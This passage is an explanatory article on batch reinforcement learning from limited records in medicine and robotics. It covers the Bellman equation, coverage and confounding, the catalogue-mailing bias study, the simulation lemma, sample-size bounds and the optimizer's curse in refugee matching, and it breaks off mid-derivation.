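# Batch reinforcement learning with limited data in medicine and robotics: reliability before deployment

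## Learning sequential decisions from past records

Batch reinforcement learning is a family of methods for computing a decision rule from a fixed set of past records, such as hospital charts or logs of a robot's movements. The decisions are made in sequence, and each one changes the situation for the next. A doctor sets a drug dose, sees how the patient responds, and sets the next dose. A robot pushes an object, then chooses its next move based on where the object ended up. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds rules for such problems by trial and error, often over a very large number of attempts, whereas batch methods use only the existing records.

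Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, chose the word "batch" because the computation uses the whole set of records at once. Most newer work uses "offline", which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) treat as a synonym in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

Such methods suit medicine and robotics because both fields collect records routinely, while experiments are slow or dangerous. But records of the right kind are often scarce in both fields, and a rule computed from few records can seem good before deployment and perform worse in use.

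### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain whatever matters from the past.

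One medical example is the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds a Markov decision process from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It divides each hospital stay into four-hour blocks and groups similar patient conditions into 713 states, with three more for survival, death and the end of the episode. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Survival earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1) because the aim is for the patient to survive, however long the treatment takes.

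The TriFinger robot has three small arms, each with three joints, around an arena that holds a cube. The task is to push or lift the cube to a target. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) describes the state by joint angles, speeds, fingertip forces and the cube's position, among other things. An action is a set of joint torques, updated 50 times a second, and the reward rises as the cube nears the target. These states and actions vary continuously, so they can't be listed in a table.

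A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records. For ICU-Sepsis, it is the clinicians' past practice, which Choudhary and colleagues estimated by counting how often each dose followed each state. For the TriFinger, it is a set of control programs that the researchers had trained in simulation. The baseline policy is the one now in use, which a new policy must beat. In a hospital, it is often much the same as the behaviour policy.

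The value of a policy π is the total reward that it should collect on average from a given starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

In ICU-Sepsis, this number is the patient's probability of survival. The horizon is the number of decisions in a sequence. A TriFinger pushing episode lasts 15 seconds and contains 750 decisions, while a five-day hospital stay divided into four-hour blocks contains 30. If a process has no fixed end, 1/(1−γ) serves as an effective horizon, which is 100 decisions when γ = 0.99.

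### The Bellman equation

Comparing actions requires a slightly finer quantity, the action value Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation ties the action values of neighbouring states together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the agent takes the best action in each of them. The equation breaks a long plan into single steps.

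Suppose one dose has a 70% chance of taking a patient to a state where the best further treatment gives a 90% chance of survival, and a 30% chance of taking the patient to a state where it gives a 50% chance. The value of that dose is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If another dose always leads to a state with an 80% chance of survival, it is the better choice, and the value of the present state is 0.80. That 0.80 can then be used to calculate the values of states one step earlier.

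When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, value iteration solves the equation. It starts from any guess for Q, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. If γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge to the one correct solution. The best policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

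### Two ways from records to a policy

In practice nobody knows the transition probabilities, and the records have to stand in for them. One way is to estimate the model by counting. If clinicians gave a certain dose 50 times in a certain state, and the patient moved to a certain other state on 10 of those occasions, the estimated probability of that transition is 10/50. In general,

P̂(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

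where C stands for the number of occurrences in the records. Value iteration then runs on the estimated table as though it were the true one. That last step is convenient and also risky, since the solution makes no distinction between a probability that rests on 2,000 observations and one that rests on two.

The alternative is to estimate the action values directly, without a table of transitions, as Ernst and colleagues do in fitted Q-iteration. Their method breaks the records into entries, each with a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. On the first pass, a regression method (any method that learns to predict a number from examples) predicts the immediate reward from the state and the action. This estimates Q when only one decision remains. On the second pass, the target for each entry becomes its reward plus γ times the highest value that the first estimate assigns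 to any action in the next state. A new regression on these targets covers two decisions, and each further pass adds one more. The final policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

The method can handle continuous measurements because regression generalises from the entries in the records to states that do not appear in them. Ernst and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees, and later researchers often used neural networks. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017) describes an early hospital application, deciding when to take intensive-care patients off breathing machines.

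Ernst and colleagues bound the loss from stopping after N passes by 2γᴺB/(1−γ)², where B is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, this bound falls below one unit of reward only after close to a thousand passes. It covers only the loss from stopping early and assumes that each regression is exact. Real regressions make errors, and an error in one pass enters the targets of the next, so small errors can grow over many passes. Regression also returns a value for every action, including actions that never occur in the records, and the maximum in the target selects such an action whenever its estimated value happens to be highest.

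### What trial and error costs

Trying out actions would correct many of these mistakes, because the learner would soon see when results were worse than it had estimated, but this is mostly unacceptable with patients. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, call it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients. A learner that explores would also have to give some patients treatments that it estimates to be worse. There are exceptions where the risk is low. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observes that a phone health app may permit rapid randomisation that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

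On robots, the obstacle to learning by trial and error is more often the time and supervision it takes, though an untrained policy can also break the machine or hurt someone nearby. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured both on a cheap home-built arm that carried a cube from a table to a tray and back. In its first session, which lasted ten minutes, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in 6. The failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of movement, and a person had to step in once. In five later sessions, totaling 51 minutes, failures took 27% of the movement time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another. This is a small study of one arm, but its policies came from human demonstrations and did not change during the sessions, so an arm that began by moving at random would presumably waste much more time.

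Robots can learn quickly by trial and error on real hardware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called SERL that learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes, and another, DayDreamer, with which a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in an hour. But SERL depended on automatic rewards and resets, which somebody has to build for each task, and the survey adds that safe exploration still requires human oversight. Past records are therefore attractive mainly where trial and error would take a lot of time, engineering or supervision.

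### Why a large database can hold little data

Seventeen thousand patients provide only seventeen thousand trajectories, each a path through the states with one outcome at the end. Cutting each stay into shorter blocks adds rows to the database but no survivals or deaths. Robot data has the same limitation. The TriFinger pushing datasets contain 2.8 million transitions each, but these come from 3,840 episodes and 16 hours of operation, and two transitions a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

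The records are also spread unevenly across states and actions. With 713 states and 25 actions, ICU-Sepsis has 17,825 state-action pairs. Only 2,238 of them, about one in eight, occur more than 20 times, according to the count in Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* Choudhary and colleagues had already removed the states in which no action passed that threshold. Clinicians do similar things in similar situations, so common doses have many examples and unusual ones have almost none. With 716 possible next states for every pair, the full transition table has nearly 13 million entries.

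Learning can succeed even when some entries in the table are inaccurate. Chen and colleagues prove that a near-optimal policy can be learned from far fewer samples than the table has entries, provided that the records contain what the best policy would do, which nobody knows beforehand.

### Too few samples, missing actions and confounding

Three different defects in the records can mislead a learner, and they call for different remedies.

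Sampling error is the inaccuracy that comes from estimating something from few observations, and it shrinks as more records of the same kind are added. If a treatment's true recovery rate is 80%, an estimate from 21 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and an estimate from 2,100 patients has a standard error of about 0.9.

Missing coverage means the records contain few or none of the states and actions that a new policy would visit and choose. More records of the same kind may not help. Chen and colleagues give a small example with two options, whose true average rewards are 1 and 0. The records contain the good option N − 1 times and the bad one once, and each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the higher recorded average will pick the bad one with a probability of at least 7.5%, however large N becomes, because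 all the additional records are of the good option, which was already well known.

One measure of coverage compares how often the best policy would visit a state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second across all pairs. A ratio near 1 means that the records closely resemble those the best policy would produce. The ratio is infinite if the best policy needs an action that the records lack.

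Riachi and colleagues describe how such a gap affected a 2017 sepsis study. The reward penalised high organ-failure scores, and the learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and their rewards were low because they were so ill. The records held no similar patients who had gone without it, so the algorithm could not learn that leaving them untreated might be even worse.

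Confounding arises when something unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of experienced doctors who treat aggressively when they sense a severe underlying condition. Severe cases tend to end badly whatever the treatment, so aggressive treatment looks harmful in the data even where it helps. Write u for the unrecorded factor. The records show the average reward

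Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of u, whereas the effect of choosing the action deliberately is

Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The two differ whenever the action in the records carries information about u.

A hypothetical example shows how much recorded outcomes can differ from the effects of treatment. Suppose half of the patients in a state are severe cases. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones, and doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The records will then show 59% survival with treatment and 80% without, even though treating everyone would give 72.5% survival and treating no one would give 65%. Adding more patients would only make the misleading figures more precise. Coverage is not a problem in this example, since both choices are common in both groups.

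A record of the missing factor, a randomised trial, or an outside source of variation in the action can help against confounding. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates the last of these with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, which can make it look as if higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices but do not affect the wish to travel, so price changes caused by fuel costs can show how price affects sales. Pessimistic methods, which lower the estimated value of actions with little data, are meant to address sampling error and missing coverage. Zhao states that such caution cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

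Robot logs are largely free of confounding when a program chose every action from measurements that are also in the log, as with the TriFinger. A human operator who reacts to something the sensors miss would reintroduce it. Hospital records are likely to have all three defects at once, and *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) adds a fourth, that the patients in the records may differ from those the policy will later treat.

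Off-policy evaluation, the usual check before a new policy is used, estimates the policy's value from records that another policy produced. It takes the place of a trial run, but the same defects that can make the policy wrong can also make the estimate wrong.

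## Catalogue mailing: how small estimation errors grow over many steps

Sampling error is the easiest of these defects to study on its own, provided there are enough records to compare small samples with a very large one. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, used such records from the women's clothing division of a mail-order company. The company mailed catalogues on 133 occasions in six years, and each time it chose which customers would get one. Each copy cost about 65 cents to mail. The decisions form a sequence because a customer's purchases depend on earlier catalogues as well as the latest one.

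The researchers described each customer by the time since the last purchase, the number of items bought so far, and their average price. With four levels for each measure, there are 4³ = 64 states. The actions are to mail or not to mail, and the reward is what the customer spends in that period, less the mailing cost. The database covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each of one customer in one mailing period.

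### 250 estimates of the same value

Mannor and colleagues divided the data at random into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations each. From each subsample, they estimated the transition probabilities and rewards by counting and averaging, then calculated the value of the company's existing mailing policy. The discount factor was 0.98 per mailing period, which gives an effective horizon of 50 mailings, or a little over two years. They averaged the value over the 64 states and treated the full-data result, $28.54, as the true value.

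The subsamples were large by most standards, with about 10,000 observations per state and about 1,400 for each possible transition. The average error in a transition probability was only 0.0006. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, which does not differ significantly from the true value of $28.54. But their standard deviation was $0.97, and a 95% interval ran from $26.59 to $30.49, a range equal to 14% of the true value. A company with only one of these subsamples could not tell from the estimate alone whether it was high or low. Missing coverage and confounding cannot explain the spread, since the policy being evaluated had produced the records.

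More data reduced the spread only slowly. In an earlier version of the work, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), the standard deviation fell from about 35 cents to 16 cents as the segments grew from 0.66 million to 16.26 million transitions. Statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, which would have reduced it to about 7 cents. The 16-cent figure is rough because the data can be cut into only about ten segments of that size, but the 2007 paper reports a similar slowdown.

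### Internal and parametric variance

Two kinds of uncertainty affect what a policy will earn. Internal variance comes from chance in the process itself, since two customers in the same state can spend different amounts under the same policy even if the company knows every probability exactly. One could observe it by keeping the model fixed and following many customers. Parametric variance comes from parameter estimation error, the gap between the true probabilities and rewards and those estimated from the records. Observing it would require collecting new records many times and re-estimating the model each time, a process the 250 subsamples imitate.

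Averaging over many people removes only the internal variance. A company that mails a million customers will earn close to the expected profit per customer, because good and bad luck cancel out. But if it has overestimated the chance that a lapsed customer will buy again, the same mistake applies to every lapsed customer, and correcting it takes more or better records, not a larger mailing. The same is true of a hospital that adopts one treatment policy for all its patients, although each patient also has reason to care about internal variance.

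### Why errors in transitions do more harm

For a fixed policy, the estimated value has a compact formula:

Ŷ = (I − αP̂)⁻¹R̂

Here Ŷ is the list of estimated values, one for each state, and R̂ is the list of estimated average rewards. P̂ is the table of estimated transition probabilities under the policy, I is the identity matrix (the matrix counterpart of the number 1), and α is the paper's symbol for the discount factor γ. The inverse is shorthand for an endless sum:

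Ŷ = R̂ + γP̂R̂ + γ²P̂²R̂ + γ³P̂³R̂ + …

The first term is the reward now, the second is the expected reward one period later, and so on. Each term contains R̂ once, but the later terms multiply P̂ by itself many times.

Suppose a company has one kind of customer. An active customer brings in $1 per period and stays active with probability 0.95, and an inactive one never returns. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the value of an active customer is 1/(1 − 0.98 × 0.95) = $14.49. If the company knows the probability but is equally likely to estimate the reward at $0.90 or $1.10, its value estimates will be $13.04 and $15.94. These average to the correct $14.49, so the error in the reward causes variance but no bias.

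If the company knows the reward but is equally likely to estimate the probability at 0.93 or 0.97, its value estimates are $11.29 and $20.24, which average $15.77. That average is 9% too high, even though the estimated probability is right on average, because overestimating the probability raises the value more than an equal underestimate lowers it. With γ = 0.5, the same two errors give $1.87 and $1.94, and the bias is less than 0.1%. As γ nears 1, the matrix I − γP̂ gets close to one that has no inverse, so small changes in P̂ can change Ŷ a great deal.

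In real records, the reward errors may be correlated with the transition errors, since both come from the same observations. If they are, the reward errors also contribute to the bias.

The catalogue data partly follow this pattern. The table gives the results for subsamples of about 1.6 million observations, as percentages of the true value.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Average size of the bias | Standard deviation |
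|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12% | 3.57% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.14% | 3.37% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.42% | 3.33% |
| 0.991 | 111 | 0.99% | 3.88% |
| 0.996 | 250 | 2.38% | 5.26% |

The bias grew about twentyfold from the shortest horizon to the longest. The standard deviation fell slightly at first and hardly changed until the horizon exceeded 50 mailings. Most of the spread at γ = 0.98 therefore probably comes from noisy rewards, which matter just as much with a horizon of two. The compounding of transition errors becomes visible only at longer horizons. Percentages somewhat understate the growth in absolute error, because the value itself rises as more periods count.

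Even at the longest horizon, the bias was less than half the standard deviation. Mannor and colleagues prove that the bias is inversely proportional to the number of records, while the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of that number, so the standard deviation is the larger error when there are many records. They also derive formulas that approximate both from a single set of records, which is all a company or hospital normally has. At γ = 0.98, the true value lay within two estimated standard deviations 95.5% of the time, almost exactly the expected share. At γ = 0.996, the share dropped to 92.2% because the formulas leave out the higher-order effects of errors in P̂.

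### When the policy is optimised too

Besides evaluating a policy fixed in advance, Mannor and colleagues searched for the best mailing policy. Using all the data, they found one worth $33.59, which was $5.05 more than the company's own. They then repeated the search on 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and checked the resulting policies on the rest. Estimates from the small samples overstated the value of these policies by an average of about $2.10, which is 6.3% of $33.59 and two-fifths of the possible gain. This happens because a search for the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose values were overestimated by chance, a problem covered in detail in the refugee-matching case.

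Checking a policy on separate records corrects the estimate of its value but does not improve the policy. When the researchers used a fifth of the data for the search, the resulting policies were worth 0.4% to 1% less than the best policy, depending on the discount factor. This loss is small compared with the gain over the company's existing policy, so optimisation looks worthwhile here.

Most medical datasets are much smaller than the catalogue sample and less likely to meet the method's assumption that the records contain every action under evaluation in each state. Separate records would also not reveal confounding. If the company chose recipients using information that the three measures leave out, both parts of the data would contain the same distortion.

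### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated value caused by errors in the estimated model. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for a learner that explores and needs to know when its model of a state is good enough. Their proof compares whole paths, and the probability of a T-step path is the product of T transition probabilities. If each one is off by a small percentage, the product can be off by about T times that percentage.

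They concluded that if each probability and reward is accurate to within the order of (ε/(S·T·G))², every policy's value in the model is within ε of its true value. Here S is the number of states and G is the largest possible total reward over T steps. Later researchers found a shorter proof and a simpler bound, which Lobel and Parr (2024) set out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

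Take a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the true value of state s and V̂(s) its value in the estimated model. Let ε_R be the largest error in the average reward of any state. Let ε_T be the largest total error in the transition probabilities out of any state, which means the sum of |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)| over all next states s′. Each value satisfies a Bellman equation, without the maximum because the policy is fixed:

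V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtract the second equation from the first, and both add and subtract the term γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′). The difference then splits into three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part is the error in the immediate reward, which is at most ε_R.

The middle part is the effect of assigning some probability to the wrong next states. Probability added to some states must be taken from others, so at most ε_T/2 is misplaced. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the discounted total from a reward of 1 at every step. The middle part is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)).

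The last part is γ times an average of the value errors in the next states. If Δ is the largest value error in any state, this part is at most γΔ. Together,

Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The bound multiplies reward errors by the effective horizon and transition errors by roughly its square. The horizon is squared because a wrong transition can happen at every step, and each one can affect all the rewards that follow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that reward errors are much less serious than transition errors.

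The lemma also limits the loss from optimising on the estimated model. The model's value estimate may be up to Δ too low for the truly best policy and up to Δ too high for the policy that looks best, so the second policy can be worse than the first by at most 2Δ.

The bound assumes that every state has the largest error of any state, so actual errors can be far smaller. The survey gives a second version that uses the average error over the recorded states and actions. This version requires an additional term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the behaviour policy, and it still grows with the square of the horizon.

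Lobel and Parr identify another source of looseness. The usual proof lets a fraction ε_T/2 of the probability go astray at every step without keeping track of how much has already done so, and over a long horizon the total can exceed 100%. They replace the bound with

Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

and show that no smaller bound is possible. The table compares the two bounds for exact rewards and a total transition error of ε_T = 0.01.

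| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 1,248 | 357 |

In the last row, the usual bound is useless because it allows an error larger than any possible value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the result that the dependence on the horizon is tight. The dependence on the squared horizon is tight only while the transition error is small compared with 1 − γ. Even under the sharper bound, a transition error of one percentage point can make the estimate wrong by a third of the largest possible value when γ = 0.99.

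Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is the best possible with a two-state example. In the true model, a process stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the estimated model it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward. Estimating a patient's survival over many steps has much the same form.

### Forty-nine survivors out of fifty

Suppose 50 past patients received a certain treatment in a certain state, and 49 of them survived the next step. The estimated survival per step is 0.98, with a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02/50), or about 0.02. If treatment lasts 20 steps with the same risk at each step, the estimated survival for the whole course is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the true survival per step is one standard error lower, at 0.96, about 44% of patients survive the course, and if it is one standard error higher, at 1.00, all of them do.

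If the true figure is 0.96 and a hospital later treats 10,000 such patients, about 44% will survive, give or take one percentage point. The large number of patients removes almost all the internal variance, but the forecast of 67% is still 23 points too high.

The forecasts are also biased upward. If the true survival rate were 0.98 per step and many hospitals each estimated it from 50 of their own patients, their one-step estimates would average 0.98, but their 20-step forecasts would average 71.5%, nearly five points above the true 66.8%. More than a third of the hospitals would see no deaths among their 50 patients and so forecast that everyone survives all 20 steps.

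The error has such a large effect because all 20 steps depend on a single estimate. If each step had its own 50 patients, the errors would be independent and would partly cancel. The standard error of the 20-step figure would then be about 6 percentage points instead of about 27, but this would require 1,000 observations instead of 50.

### How many records a good policy needs

The error in an estimated probability shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and the simulation lemma multiplies that error by the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). As a first estimate, keeping the value error below ε would therefore take a number of observations per state that grows as 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

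The fourth power is too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues point out that the crude calculation assumes the largest possible uncertainty about future reward at every step. The total reward can't exceed 1/(1−γ), so its variance can't exceed 1/(1−γ)². That limit applies to all the steps combined, so a typical step contributes much less than the maximum. Accounting for this removes one factor of the horizon.

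For learning a policy in the tabular case, where each state and action has its own entry in a table, the number of records needed is of the order of

N ≈ S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²)

N is the number of recorded transitions, S is the number of states, and C* is the coverage ratio introduced earlier. ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy's value when each reward is between 0 and 1. The formula omits a constant and logarithmic factors, so it is better suited to comparing problems than to calculating a sample size.

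Chen and colleagues prove that a method that lowers its value estimates where data are sparse needs at most this order of records. They also prove that with fewer than a fixed fraction of that number, any method will miss the target at least a quarter of the time on some problem of this kind. By comparison, the guarantee Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 could require a number of visits to each state that grows with the eighth power of the horizon.

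Halving the acceptable error ε requires four times as many records. Doubling the effective horizon, for example from 50 decisions to 100, requires eight times as many, and doing both requires 32 times as many. Part of the increase from a longer horizon comes from holding ε fixed while the largest possible value doubles. If ε doubles too, so that it stays the same percentage of the largest possible value, doubling the horizon requires only twice as many records.

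The formula assumes that the rewards are known and that the transitions are independent samples, whereas hospital records consist of whole stays. For stays with H decisions each, and transition probabilities that may differ from one decision to the next, Chen and colleagues give the number of patients needed as roughly H³·S·C*/ε². Doubling the decisions per stay from 30 to 60 would then require eight times as many patients for the same ε. This estimate covers the worst case, in which every step can give a reward of up to 1. When the only reward is survival at the end, the total can't exceed 1, and fewer patients may be enough.

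## Refugee matching: why the best-looking policy disappoints

When Mannor and colleagues searched small samples of the catalogue data for the best mailing policy, the policies they found earned less than estimated. Refugee placement is a simpler setting for studying this problem. A resettlement agency makes only one decision for each arriving family, choosing among several dozen locations, so errors cannot build up over time. Any systematic gap between estimate and result therefore comes from how researchers choose the policy and estimate its value.

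Several researchers have proposed placing refugees using a statistical model that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in every location. An optimisation program then picks the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published studies estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%, but they based those estimates on the same kind of predictions that had selected the assignment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests whether such estimates can be trusted.

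### Three options with a true value of zero

The underlying problem is the optimizer's curse. The option chosen for its high estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options whose true values are all exactly 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

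The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 25 options, the number of dose combinations in ICU-Sepsis, it would be about 1.97.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

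Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first inequality holds because μⱼ is the highest true value, and the second because Vᵢ is the highest estimate. The estimate for option j is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

Disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then chosen more often. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes that figure to a simulation error. Errors shared by all the options also do less harm. If a model is too optimistic about the job market everywhere, all locations look better by the same amount and the ranking does not change.

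Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be sensible. If all the estimates are equally reliable, that option is usually the best choice, and only the forecast needs lowering. The choice also becomes less reliable when some estimates are noisier than others, because an option with a noisy estimate needs less real merit to rank first.

Bastani and colleagues call this effect in data-driven decisions the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the worth of an oil field tends to win it and overpay.

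### A maximum at every step

Batch reinforcement learning takes a maximum when estimating values as well as when choosing the final policy, because the Bellman equation uses the highest estimated action value in the next state. That maximum is too high on average, which inflates the estimated value of the previous state.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give a formula for one step, which goes back to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. If m actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

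ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With 25 actions and errors of at most 0.1, the excess is 0.092. Suppose the choice of action makes no difference in any state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. The estimated value of a state then includes an excess of 0.092 from its own maximum, 0.99 × 0.092 from the next state's, and so on. The total is 0.092/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.2, compared with a largest possible value of 100. Repeated maximisation pushes the value error upward, whereas the error for a fixed policy under the simulation lemma can go in either direction.

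Overestimation is larger where estimates vary more or where there are more actions to choose from, as *ADDQ* (2025) also concludes. A learner can therefore come to prefer actions that lead to states it knows little about, whereas equal overestimation everywhere would leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

Overestimation does not require random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the exact values of each of ten equally good actions, using a different set of states for each action. The curves were wrong between the fitted points, and the highest of the ten was too high almost everywhere. They also examined DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games with a neural network. It overestimated its future scores, in some games vastly, and in two extreme cases its actual scores dropped when the overestimates began. DQN could at least collect new results by continuing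 to play, which a batch learner cannot do.

Their remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of action values. One set is used to choose the action in the next state and the other to estimate its value, so an error that makes an action look good does not also inflate the target. In the original version, each record updates only one of the two sets, so each set is trained on about half the data. Later methods average several sets or take the lowest of their estimates, according to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026). Separate estimates help only as far as their errors differ, and two models trained on the same kind of records can make the same mistake.

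### Gains of 60% where none were possible

To find out how large a false gain can be, Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of the refugee problem in which no assignment could beat random placement. They drew ages, education levels, countries of origin and other characteristics from the distributions in a 2018 study of American refugee placement. They also used the same number of locations, 43, and the same shares of refugees per location. The probability that refugee x finds work in location t was

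f(x, t) = ½ · f_X(x) + ½ · f_L(t)

where f_X depends only on the person and f_L only on the place. Some people find work more easily than others and some places have more jobs, but no person suits one place better than another. Suppose two refugees have personal effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two cities with room for one refugee each have effects of 0.5 and 0.1. One assignment gives employment probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15, and the other gives 0.35 and 0.35. Both add up to 0.70. As long as every location is full, expected employment is the same for every possible assignment.

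The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones, and then used the same models to estimate the result. They ran the evaluation 250 times for each type of model. With boosted decision trees, the method used in the 2018 study, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Penalised logistic regression and a form of random forest also produced false gains, though smaller ones.

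Averaging over many refugees does not cancel the errors, because the program selects a favourable error for almost every one of them. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a statistics blog, describes the same effect in decision trees, where picking the better-looking option in each subgroup and then averaging over the subgroups overstates the overall value. The boosted-tree method also used a separate model for each location, so each model had, on average, fewer than 800 of the 33,000 records.

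One of the published studies defended its estimate by retraining the model on resampled versions of the data (bootstrapping) and showing that the gain hardly changed. In the simulation, the same method reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large. It did not help at all for logistic regression, because each retrained model had the same errors as the original. It removed most of the bias for random forests, but their estimates also had substantial errors in other versions of the simulation.

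The simulation shows that the evaluation method can produce a large estimated gain when the true gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues say that it does not show the published matching policies are useless. The 60% figure is specific to this set-up, and under other settings the other two model types had larger biases than boosted trees.

### How common the practice is

Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal on quantitative decision-making. From 875 search results, they selected 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision, and reported the improvement. All but two relied on model-based evaluation, in which a model estimates the outcomes of decisions nobody took. Of those 53 papers, 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it, and 16 (30%) concerned healthcare. Only nine gave a confidence interval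 for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounted for the search that had produced the policy.

The selection favoured papers whose abstracts claimed an improvement, and it covered only one journal, so the share may be different in medical research. Still, the healthcare papers show that the practice extends to decisions about patients.

### Why four common defences fail

Researchers usually defend model-based evaluation on one or more of four grounds: the model predicts accurately, past treatment was random, the type of model is flexible enough to represent the truth, or separate data went into choosing and evaluating the policy. Suppose a researcher splits the data completely and trains a second model, Q̂, only for the evaluation. If Q* is the true average outcome and π(X) is the treatment that the new policy gives to person X, the expected error of the estimate is

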